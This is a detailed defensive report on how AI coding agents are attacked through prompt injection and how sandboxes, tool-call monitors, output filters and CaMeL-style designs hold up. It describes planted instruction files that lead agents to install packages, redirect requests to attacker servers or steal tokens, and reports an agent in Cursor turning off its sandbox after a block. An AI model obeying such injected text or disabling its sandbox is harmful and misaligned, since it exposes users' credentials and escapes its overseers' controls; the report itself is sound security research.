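Google's reply depends on the user's decision to trust the repository. Many coding tools ask whether to trust a folder when someone first opens it, and they should not act on its settings until the user agrees. Because of its three start-up flaws, Claude Code acted on those settings before the user agreed. A developer who downloaded a repository only to look at a proposed change could trigger an attacker's hook just by starting Claude Code there.

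Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making its software wait until the user had accepted the trust prompt before reading or running project settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer the way they would a request from the internet.

Codex has also run code from a folder that a user merely opened. Researchers from Compass Security found the flaw responsible, which was in how Codex handled the arguments of Git commands, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). They reported it in June 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time the advisory appeared in September. This was a conventional software flaw, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped the code from running.

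Even when a tool asks for approval at the right moment, that approval can become outdated. Check Point Research found that Codex's command-line version tied trust to the location of a project's settings file rather than its contents. An attacker could submit a harmless version, wait for people to accept it, and replace it later without triggering a new prompt. Docker's credential proxy had much the same flaw, as it reused an approval after the destination had changed.

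The developer in the patch review probably told her editor to trust her company's project folder when she first opened it. Every patch she accepts from an outsider adds content to that folder, but the editor doesn't prompt her again.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Coding tools increasingly include a browser to let the agent or the user preview web pages. An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. It stops pages from running commands on the computer or writing the text in the address bar, and it stops a local file from reading the user's other files. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the security company Forever Security tested five products and found that each had weakened one of these protections.

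In Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a local web page could read files anywhere on the disk once the developer clicked a link that the assistant offered while setting up a project. In Forever's test, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. Codex had no folder restriction. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted such pages to the project folder, but the restriction did not cover background scripts that a page could start.

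GitHub Copilot's browser let a page choose the address that the browser displayed, so an attacker could show GitHub's real address above a fake login form. The agent's list of open tabs also showed the false address. The attack works without any code escaping the sandbox, because the user enters their password into the fake form. GitHub fixed the flaw on 13 October 2026.

The preview-pane flaw that Noma Labs found in Claude Code's desktop version worked much like Forever's file-reading attack. The attacker disguised a web page as a report on how much of a project's code its tests cover. According to Cybernews, a malicious script ran when the victim asked Claude Code to review or edit the report and the program displayed it. A background script, the same kind of component Forever had used, got around Anthropic's first fix. Version 1.30096.1 closes both routes.

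Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted the one that Noma filed a day later. Microsoft also declined Forever's report. Both companies answered that the user had already trusted the project. OpenAI had not replied to a report from 27 July, and neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix by 29 October.

Gal Weizman of Forever responded that an AI coding tool is unusable in a folder the user doesn't trust, so everyone accepts the trust prompt, which in practice "provides zero protection to the user". He gave no figures for how many people accept. The vendors have a point, since a trusted project can usually run code through its build scripts anyway. But a developer who agrees to work on a project has not agreed to let its web pages read her login keys. If she runs the project's code in a sandbox because she doubts it, a preview pane that bypasses the sandbox removes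 that protection. Anthropic's decision to fix the flaw Noma reported suggests that it doesn't consider the trust prompt sufficient either.

### Instruction files that strangers plant

Many coding agents look for an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, when they start work in a folder. Developers use this file to describe a project's conventions. The model treats it more like an order from the user than a document under review, so it is useful to an attacker who can place one where an agent will work.

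Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the company Forever found a plain-text file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious software package. Forever's product blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file arrived, but a website can save a file to that folder without a click, and the operating system's warnings about downloaded programs don't apply to plain text. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, according to the company's data.

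Forever then tested whether agents would comply. Codex installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless substitute. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file with instructions to change a setting so that its requests would go to an attacker-controlled server instead of to Anthropic. Claude Code complied about half the time. Its requests carry the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also got code to run within the same session.

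Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts behind any of these rates. If Forever had tried the Claude Code attack only ten times, five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The results also don't rank the two products, because each was tested with a different file that had a different goal, although Forever found Claude Code much harder to fool.

A more controlled experiment suggests that where the malicious text appears matters a great deal. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same text in a debugging document, a program's log, and an error message that a program returned in response to the agent's own action. The attack succeeded in 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3% of attempts respectively against GPT-5.4-mini, and in 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages are consistent with 45 attempts each, enough to make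 the difference between the document and the error message clear.

The debugging document had far less effect than Forever's planted files, although both were text files on disk. The most likely explanation is that agents are supposed to obey instruction files but only consult a debugging document. Forever's files also imitated routine engineering guidance at length, and the researchers noted that the agent refused a short request to install a package.

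Complete products did not reliably resist the error messages either. Fu and colleagues report attack success rates of 61.3% against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Both products blocked several attacks that explicitly named sensitive commands or files, but many of these worked again once the researchers rephrased them as general advice for fixing the error. Developers can't solve this by hiding error messages, because agents need them to debug software.

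Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That argument is reasonable for reading the file, but not for everything the agent does afterward. Codex changed its own settings before it installed the package, and Claude Code changed where it sent its requests. A vendor can prohibit both changes without deciding which instruction files are genuine.

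### Ways to run a command without the sandbox

A hijacked agent does not need to trick another program if it can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Coding tools often allow such requests because some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox. In Claude Code, the process that runs outside the sandbox can grant the request, and the command then runs without the sandbox's protection.

In Forever's test of Cursor's browser, a web page contained a command hidden behind an innocent-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user could approve it by pressing Enter once. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and its success depended on the model. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it.

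An option to retry a failed command with fewer restrictions is risky because an agent can easily mistake a security refusal for a technical fault. Agents learn to get past errors, and retrying this way often fixes them. The approval prompt also reaches the user at a bad moment, when a failed command is blocking the task she just asked for.

A developer can read an approval prompt correctly and still authorise an attack. In January 2026, Pillar disclosed another flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708. Docker explains that certain commands built into the shell ran without approval even when they were not on the user's list of permitted commands. An injection could use them to change the shell's settings so that an otherwise harmless command would run the attacker's code once the developer approved it.

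An earlier flaw in Codex let the agent influence the sandbox boundary. Fogel reports that Codex used a working folder chosen by the model to decide where the model could write. This breaks the rule that the agent must not be able to affect the enforcement.

The first version of Claude Cowork, which ran entirely inside a virtual machine, allowed no exceptions to its sandbox. Even if an injection manipulated the model and the model then convinced the user, neither could approve an exception. This design also blocks some legitimate tasks, which the user has to do by hand or enable by changing what the machine can access before the agent starts. The added safety is usually worth that inconvenience for an office worker who cannot judge a shell command.

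### Tool servers on the host

Cowork later gained a different route to the host through its local tool servers. Agents often use tool servers, small programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to reach databases, calendars and other services. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's local servers inside the virtual machine but moved them to the host because they were harder to audit inside the machine, they broke when it was updated, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as a local database.

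A tool server on the host has whatever rights the operating system gives it, often those of the user. The virtual machine still confines the agent's own code, but the agent can call any tool the server offers. If one of those tools runs arbitrary commands, a hijacked agent can run them outside the virtual machine. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Allowing a server this way is safer than an approval prompt in one respect, because someone decides in advance rather than during an attack.

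That advantage disappears if a project's settings determine which servers run. Expert Insights' *OpenAI Codex CLI Flaw Enabled Silent RCE Through Project Files* (2025) reports that Codex loaded tool-server definitions from a project's settings whenever someone started Codex there. A local server's definition includes the command that starts it, so a stranger's repository could run a command on the developer's computer.

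Remote tool servers avoid this risk because they run on someone else's machine. But their operators can change them after a user has approved them, whereas a company can inspect a local server's code and keep using the same version. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

### Attacks that outlast the session

Many of these attacks leave behind files or settings that take effect later. The Antigravity task runs when the project next opens. The settings that Codex changed in Forever's test applied to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, ran the attacker's command. NVIDIA's red team points out that a poisoned hook in a shared repository can reach everyone who downloads it.

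An injection can also persist in text that an agent keeps between sessions, including the product's memory, instruction files, project folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. If an attacker's instruction gets into any of these, the agent loads it again every time it starts, even after the original web page or email is gone. Agents increasingly keep notes about the user and the work, and Anthropic expects the share of context that survives between sessions to keep growing. Anthropic suggests scanning this material at the start of each session, though a scanner can miss an instruction just as the model can.

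Starting each session in a fresh sandbox removes malicious programs and settings that an attacker left in the old one. It doesn't clean a project folder that the user mounts again or a memory file that the product stores elsewhere, so the developer would have to check those too after a suspected attack. Forever also advises replacing the agent's login token, since a stolen one keeps working.

### Blocking writes to configuration files

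NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory: limits on network traffic, a block on writing files outside the project folder, and a block on writing configuration files anywhere. The last is the most relevant to hooks, tool servers and instruction files. It is unusually strict, because the agent may not change configuration files even with the user's approval. Only the user can edit them, by hand.

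A ban on writing configuration files anywhere covers both changes that agents made in Forever's tests, but a block on writes outside the project may not. Codex changed settings for the whole computer, which that block would probably have stopped. Claude Code's changed setting took effect when it next started in the same folder, so the agent may well have written it inside the project, where the block does not apply.

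NVIDIA also recommends, but does not require, sandboxing the entire editor, including its hooks, tool servers and other helper programs. A planted command would still run, but only with the sandbox's limited permissions. The table shows how both controls would apply to the failures described above, based on how the attacks worked rather than on tests.

| Failure | Ban on agent changes to configuration files | Sandbox around the whole editor |
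|---|---|---|
| Cursor hook, Antigravity task | Prevents the attack | Limits the damage |
| Modified Python interpreter | No effect, because the interpreter is a program | Limits the damage |
| Codex's exempt Git command | Works only if exempt commands must obey it too | Helps only if it covers exempt commands and the developer's own Git commands |
| Docker's background service | No effect | Helps only if the sandbox blocks the service |
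| Settings loaded before the trust prompt | No effect, because the attacker supplied the file | Limits the damage |
| Browser pages that read the disk | No effect | Prevents it if the sandbox also hides other files |
| Planted instruction files | Prevents the change of settings, not the package installation | Limits the damage |
| False address in Copilot's browser | No effect | No effect |

The operating system has to enforce a ban on editing settings files. NVIDIA explains that a coding tool can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once the command starts other programs. An agent that may not edit a settings file directly could write a short script that does. An operating system rule applies to the script as well, provided no command is exempt from the sandbox.

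Someone also has to decide which files count as configuration, and Antigravity's incomplete list shows how easy it is to miss some. Lisichkin argues that no list of permitted or forbidden writes will close the gap permanently, and that editors should stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote. Editors would then have to record which files came from the agent, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. A ban works well with a sandbox around the editor, because the ban stops the known routes now and the sandbox limits the harm from files that nobody thought to list.

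Neither approach can cover code, which is the agent's main product, and banning the agent from writing code would make it useless. If a developer runs the agent's code on the host, that code runs with all her permissions. She can reduce the risk by also running the project and its tests inside the sandbox, and by reading changes before they go to a build server that holds publishing credentials.

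## Checking each tool call against fixed rules

An email agent needs permission to send email, so a hijacked one can forward the user's private messages to an attacker through the same mail server and account it uses for normal work. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this because no code has to escape it, and an egress allowlist doesn't because the mail server is on the list. The malicious email differs from a legitimate one only in its recipient and text.

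The program that runs the agent's loop receives both as separate arguments of the tool call before it executes anything. Developers can put a reference monitor at this point, applying Anderson's idea to tool calls instead of system calls. The monitor checks the proposed call against a set of rules, and the program executes the call only if the rules allow it. Otherwise, the program can return an error to the model, which may then try something else. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that can also stop the agent, ask the user to inspect the call, or substitute a different action.

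A monitor that checks tool calls against fixed rules is ordinary code, so instructions injected into emails or web pages can't override it. However, it blocks only the harmful calls that its rules cover.

### A rule for the patch review

The patch-reviewing agent's comment tool takes three arguments: a repository, a patch number and the text to post. The developer might write this rule for it:

*Allow a comment if the repository is the company's project. Refuse all other comments.*

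She then asks the agent to review patch 418, whose commit message contains an injection.

| Proposed comment | Verdict | Right verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| On patch 418 in the company's project: "Tests pass, one unused variable" | Allowed | Yes |
| In a stranger's repository, with some of the company's unpublished code | Blocked | Yes |
| On patch 431 in the company's project: "Reviewed, safe to merge" | Allowed | No |

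Patch 431 also comes from the attacker, and the agent has not reviewed it. The rule allows the comment because the tool and the repository are both permitted, even though the attacker chose the patch number.

The developer could tighten the rule to allow comments only on patch 418, since she named that patch in her request, but someone would then have to write another rule for the next patch. She cannot specify the comment's text in advance, because writing it is the agent's job, so a false "safe to merge" on patch 418 would still get through.

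Many simple monitors check only the tool's name, so they cannot stop an attack that needs only a tool the user's task already requires, called with a different argument. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) found that 85 of 609 AgentDojo attack cases, about one in seven, were of this kind.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) estimates that attacks on AgentDojo still succeed 9.6% of the time when an agent built on GPT-4o is restricted by a plain tool allowlist. The estimate comes from replaying recorded runs and removing the forbidden calls. It is probably too low, because a live agent might find another way to carry out the attack after a refusal.

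### Who writes Progent's rules

Progent, an open-source monitor, checks the tool name and arguments in each call. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the monitor refuses any call that no rule permits. Developers can run Progent as a proxy between an agent and its tools without changing the agent.

A person can write the rules and inspect them before use. But rules that must cover every future request tend to be loose, and writing new ones for each request takes time. *Progent* (2025) therefore also lets a language model derive rules from the user's task. If the model writes them before the agent has read any outside content, an attacker cannot influence them.

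Some tasks need permissions that nobody can predict at the start. If the developer asks the agent to notify whoever reported a bug, the agent learns the person's name only when it opens the bug report. Progent therefore lets a model update the rules during the task. But the model bases its updates on tool results, which an attacker may have written. The attacker can try to make a malicious call look like a necessary step so that the model adds a rule permitting it.

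Progent limits this risk with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones would refuse. If so, the update needs approval. Otherwise, the update only narrows the agent's permissions and can take effect immediately. This prevents a model from widening its own permissions without approval, but a tired user may still approve a request to widen them.

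### Progent's results and a small independent test

Narisetty and colleagues cite Progent's developers, who reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated tasks and attacks. The developers also attacked the updating model while simulating a user who approved every expansion, and about 0.5% to 4.2% of those attacks succeeded.

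In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both to act as the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step to get the model that updates the rules to permit it.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
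| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat system | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The test used only the first eight user tasks in each setting. No attack succeeded in the office workspace even without Progent, so the evidence comes from the sixteen tasks in the other two settings. The chat percentages are consistent with 40 attack cases repeated three times, in which case 10.8% and 4.2% would be about four and two successes per round. The repeats gave similar results, but they reused the same cases, so they add little evidence about other tasks.

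The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its harmless wording made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, which would explain why the attack did worse than the standard one. They wrote a single template by hand and did not use an automated search to find better wording or test an attack that uses only calls the rules permit. Their company is building security tools on the same principle, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

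A stronger agent could give different results. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which also tested Qwen2.5-7B, cautions that a small agent completes fewer tasks and is less easily hijacked than a frontier one. The paper also tried replacing the monitor with a language model as judge. A 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 38 to 9 in 389 cases, but a 7-billion-parameter judge had no detectable overall effect. Once Progent's rules exist, its fixed checks don't depend on the choice of judge.

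In the Qwen test, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. The agent completed 31.9% of the banking tasks with or without Progent, so the entire drop came from tasks in the chat system and the office workspace. Progent also increased the number of model calls per task about fifteenfold, because a model wrote the rules and reconsidered them after each tool call.

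*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a rule-enforcing layer without relying on the model to resist the attack. It inserts the attacker's tool call directly into an AgentDojo run and records whether the layer stops it. Of 609 such attacks, 18 (3.0%) succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a particular combination of actions. The layer is not Progent, but the result suggests that a monitor with good rules can stop most AgentDojo attacks even when the agent obeys the attacker completely.

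### Tying each argument to its source

ToolFence is designed for attacks that use a permitted tool with the wrong argument. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a vetted list of tools, but no outside content. It writes a set of permissions, each of which covers one tool and limits how often the agent may use it. Every argument gets one of three conditions:

- It must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
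- It must come from a named part of a named tool's output.
- The agent may choose it freely, because it doesn't affect who receives something or what the agent may do.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The permission covers one payment, with the recipient and amount copied from the request. The monitor allows that payment. If injected text gets the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead, the monitor blocks the payment because the recipient doesn't match. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay, because the agent has used up its one permitted call.

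In the patch review, ToolFence could tie the comment tool to patch 418 without the developer writing a rule. The text would remain free.

When the agent needs a call that the original permissions don't cover, another model reviews the proposal and may add a permission. The ordinary monitor then checks the call before it runs. Li and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks with several models. These are the attack success rates for an agent built on Qwen3-max:

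| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text appears | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results, such as emails and web pages | 21.2% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and the agent's memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Several records spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

When it was not under attack, the agent completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence.

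Li and colleagues ran Agent Security Bench on an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, removing one part of the defense at a time. The argument checks provided most of the security. Without them, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The model that grants new permissions mainly helped the agent complete tasks. Removing it barely changed attack success, but task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

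The AgentDojo attacks used six standard templates. An automated attacker refined the AgentLAB attacks in advance, and their text then stayed fixed. Neither set tests how ToolFence would perform against an attacker who had studied it and targeted the model that grants permissions.

In a separate test of the permission checks, the monitor accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls, or 1.75%. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The calls passed the check because the user's request was an approved source for the number, a problem that better code would not fix.

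The 1.75% figure also makes the system look better than it is. About 226 of the 285 calls appear to be violations that the researchers constructed by using a permission at the wrong stage or after it had expired. If all five accepted calls were among the other 59, the acceptance rate for that group would be about 8%.

### When the task depends on untrusted text

The landlord case is one example of a wider problem. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, ToolFence can require the recipient to come from that file, but an attacker who can alter the file can choose the recipient without breaking the rule. The AgentLAB attacks similarly planted false options in the records that the agent consulted. Li and colleagues found that when an attacker spread instructions across several records, the reviewing model could mistake a malicious step for a necessary one and grant too broad a permission.

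AgentDojo has relatively few tasks in which the agent must follow legitimate instructions from third parties. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 560 attack cases, includes such tasks. *ActGov* (2026) explains that they are especially hard for rule-based defences, because the correct target of an action often appears in the same material as the attacker's text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, tests on AgentDyn showed that Progent had problems assigning suitable rules and blocked legitimate work.

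Agents that browse the web face this difficulty on almost every page. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system has to interpret a page's structure to decide what the agent may do there, but an attacker may have written part of the page.

The strictest response is to refuse anything the original request didn't specify. Wang and colleagues found that some defences that restrict an agent's actions refuse so early that the agent can't be used for complex tasks, and that others cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. A monitor works best when the user can state the important details of a task in advance, such as the name of a company to pay.

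### When the agent's only tool is a shell

The benchmarks in which monitors do well give the agent separate tools for actions such as sending money and reading email. Coding agents usually have a shell, which accepts almost any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that had only a shell. Its benchmark contains 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. The agent issues one shell command per turn inside an isolated container.

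The researchers wrote 56 attack scenarios in which the attacker tried to steal data, tamper with it, gain higher privileges, disable safeguards, or introduce malicious software packages. They hid the attacker's instructions in places a coding agent would normally encounter, including file names, configuration files, archives, and program output.

They tested 19 models in 26,220 attack runs without defences. A language model judged each run from its log and rated 19.6% of attacks successful on average. The average was 15.4% when code checked for concrete evidence, such as an altered file. The judge's success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet's low figure is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

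Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate for GPT-5 was 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task. It still completed that task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The benchmark doesn't include the most recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its average is weak evidence of how they would perform.

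Nguyen and colleagues then adapted two defences, Progent and CaMeL, to the shell. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence them. They ran both defences on grids of 200 cases for each of five models and compared the results with undefended runs of the same cases.

| Model | No defence | Adapted CaMeL | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
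| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence produced a reduction that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The only clear change was an increase for Sonnet with Progent, which is hard to interpret because Sonnet's undefended rate may again be artificially low. The adapted Progent also cut the share of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the share fell from 54% to 17%.

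### Why one general tool defeats specific rules

A payment tool can only make payments, and a rule can check the recipient because it is a separate argument. But a shell takes a program as its argument, so reading a file, editing it, installing a package and contacting a server all appear to the monitor as calls to the same tool.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to recover the missing detail by splitting each command into the programs it would start and the places it would send or write data. They compared these with an allowlist derived from the user's task. But in many of their attacks, the harmful action uses the same programs as the legitimate work. One attack gets the agent to lower a version number in a project file, and another gets it to change an application's settings. Coding agents routinely edit such files. Rules that permit these edits may let the attack succeed, but forbidding them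 may keep the agent from finishing its job.

A command can also start other programs, which the monitor doesn't check. In the patch review, the developer wants the agent to run the project's tests, which the patch may have changed. The monitor receives no further tool calls while the tests run, so it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement to check every access.

The choice of measure may explain part of the INFUSE result. The judge counted a run as compromised if the injected text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the attack achieved nothing. A monitor is supposed to block harmful actions after the agent has decided to attempt them, so some attacks that the rules stopped could still count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues published only the judge's score for these two defences, so it's unclear how many attacks caused damage.

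The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. They reproduced Progent's rule format and its refusal of anything not permitted. From CaMeL, they kept only the principle that the policy must come from the trusted request. Their results are good evidence that rules for specific tools don't transfer easily to a shell, but they don't contradict Progent's results on AgentDojo.

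Another experiment is consistent with the idea that the choice of tools matters. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded against the shell-only agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, which offer more structured tools. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Other differences between the products could have caused part of the drop. Some attacks might also have failed if repeated against the shell-only agent, since the researchers selected only those that had worked the first time.

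Two defences that act on the model did reduce attack success. Repeating instructions to ignore commands in outside material cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, cut the rate from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the INFUSE attacks were not adapted to either defence, and Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have beaten Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

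An agent that doesn't need a shell shouldn't have one. An email agent usually needs only tools for searching, reading and drafting messages, and rules can then check each recipient. The patch reviewer could have a tool that only runs the tests in a fresh sandbox. If a coding agent needs a general shell, the operating system and the network have to enforce the limits.

Checking commands one at a time can make an attack worse. In the attack on Claude Code's auto mode that Willison described, the automatic reviewer allowed a command that started malware. Claude then noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malware, but the reviewer blocked the command. That reviewer is a model, but fixed rules could make the same mistake if they allowed the program that caused the damage but blocked the one needed to repair it.

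### Checking the reply for known secrets

A developer can also check what an agent or chatbot sends out, whatever steps produced it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026). They put three secrets in its system prompt, including a login token and a database identifier. An automated attacker sent it ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacker refined the messages that had come closest to revealing a secret.

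The researchers compared nine configurations. Every defence that relied on instructions to the model eventually leaked nearly all the protected information. Simple security instructions lasted 49 rounds, or 277 when they were repeated at the start and end of the prompt. Screening the user's messages for attacks failed after 39 rounds.

The defence that prevented leaks was an output filter, application code that compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks any reply containing matching text. The paper's headline result is no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each (30,000 in total), three with the filter alone and three with the filter and all the other defences, so 15,000 is probably the number for each configuration. With all the other defences but no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, but only of fragments.

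The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching each reply for the secrets, the chatbot's name and long phrases from the system prompt. The filter searched for much the same strings, so it would almost always block a reply that would have counted as a leak. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. They also didn't test conversations over several messages or indirect injection. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

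Even a perfect result would be for an easier problem than protecting an agent. The chatbot's operator knows the exact secrets in advance, has only one output channel to watch, and never needs to include the secrets in a reply. But an email agent has to send private information as part of its job. Sending an attachment to the user's accountant may be appropriate, while sending the same attachment to a stranger may be disastrous, so a filter that examines only the text cannot judge both emails correctly.

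A filter for known secrets is still easy to add. The developer could scan the agent's review comments for her repository token and other keys, which never belong there. The unpublished security fixes are harder to protect, because the agent could describe one in its own words. And if the agent has a shell, it can compress or encode a file before sending it, so a search for the original text finds nothing.

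## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

A tool-call monitor acts only after the model has read the attacker's text and proposed an action. Some designs never show that text to the model that chooses the actions. This prevents the attacker from persuading the agent to take a new action, but the attacker may still be able to corrupt the data that the planned actions use.

### Two models and a controller

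*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Conventional software, called the controller, carries messages between the two and executes the tool calls.

The controller gives the privileged model variable names instead of content, so the model can direct a task without reading the content itself. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as variable 1. The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as variable 2, and notifies the privileged model only that the job is done. Finally,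 the privileged model instructs the controller to display variable 2.

Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output in only one case, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that its answer is on the list. A free-form answer could contain injected instructions.

He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Even displaying a summary carries some risk. The address of a link or image in the summary can contain private data, which goes to the attacker's server when the user clicks the link or the program loads the image. The attacker can also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private text and paste it into the attacker's website.

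### How CaMeL adds checks on data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out another flaw. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there while still following its plan.

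Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but also controls where data can go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the language Python. It writes the program before the agent reads any outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
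3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and the people who may read it. It also records which values the program derived from which others, so an address taken from an untrusted email counts as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it, or asks the user.

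Information-flow control means labelling data by origin and permitted readers, and checking the labels before a program uses the data. The checks are ordinary code, so an attacker can't get past them with persuasive text.

The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planner receives the user's request but not her emails or files. The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so it could be a smaller model running on the user's own computer.

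### One request with an injection in the notes

For the request about Bob, the planner might write a program with five steps: read the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address. Suppose someone has added text to the notes that tells the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address and also lists that address as Bob's.

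The planner never reads the notes, so the program still has five steps, none of which forwards the inbox. The quarantined model may follow the injected instruction, but it has no tool for sending email. It can only return answers to the program's two queries, though the injection could make those answers false.

| What the attacker attempts | Two-model pattern | CaMeL with a suitable policy |
|---|---|---|
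| Add a step that forwards the inbox | Fails | Fails |
| Replace Bob's address | Document goes to the attacker | Interpreter refuses or asks the user |
| Replace the document's name | Bob gets the wrong document | Bob gets the wrong document if he is allowed to read it |
| Put a false statement in a summary | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The false address is harder to catch with a policy than it appears in the table, because Bob's real address comes from the same file as the attacker's and both carry the same labels. A policy that allows any address in the user's contacts will let the real one through if Bob is among them. If he isn't, the interpreter has to prompt the user to confirm either address, and she has to notice if it is wrong.

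Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users tire of frequent questions. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI, but he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about security policies. Anthropic's approval experiment supports his concern.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. This guarantee holds even if the operator sets no policies, but protection against a false address depends entirely on them.

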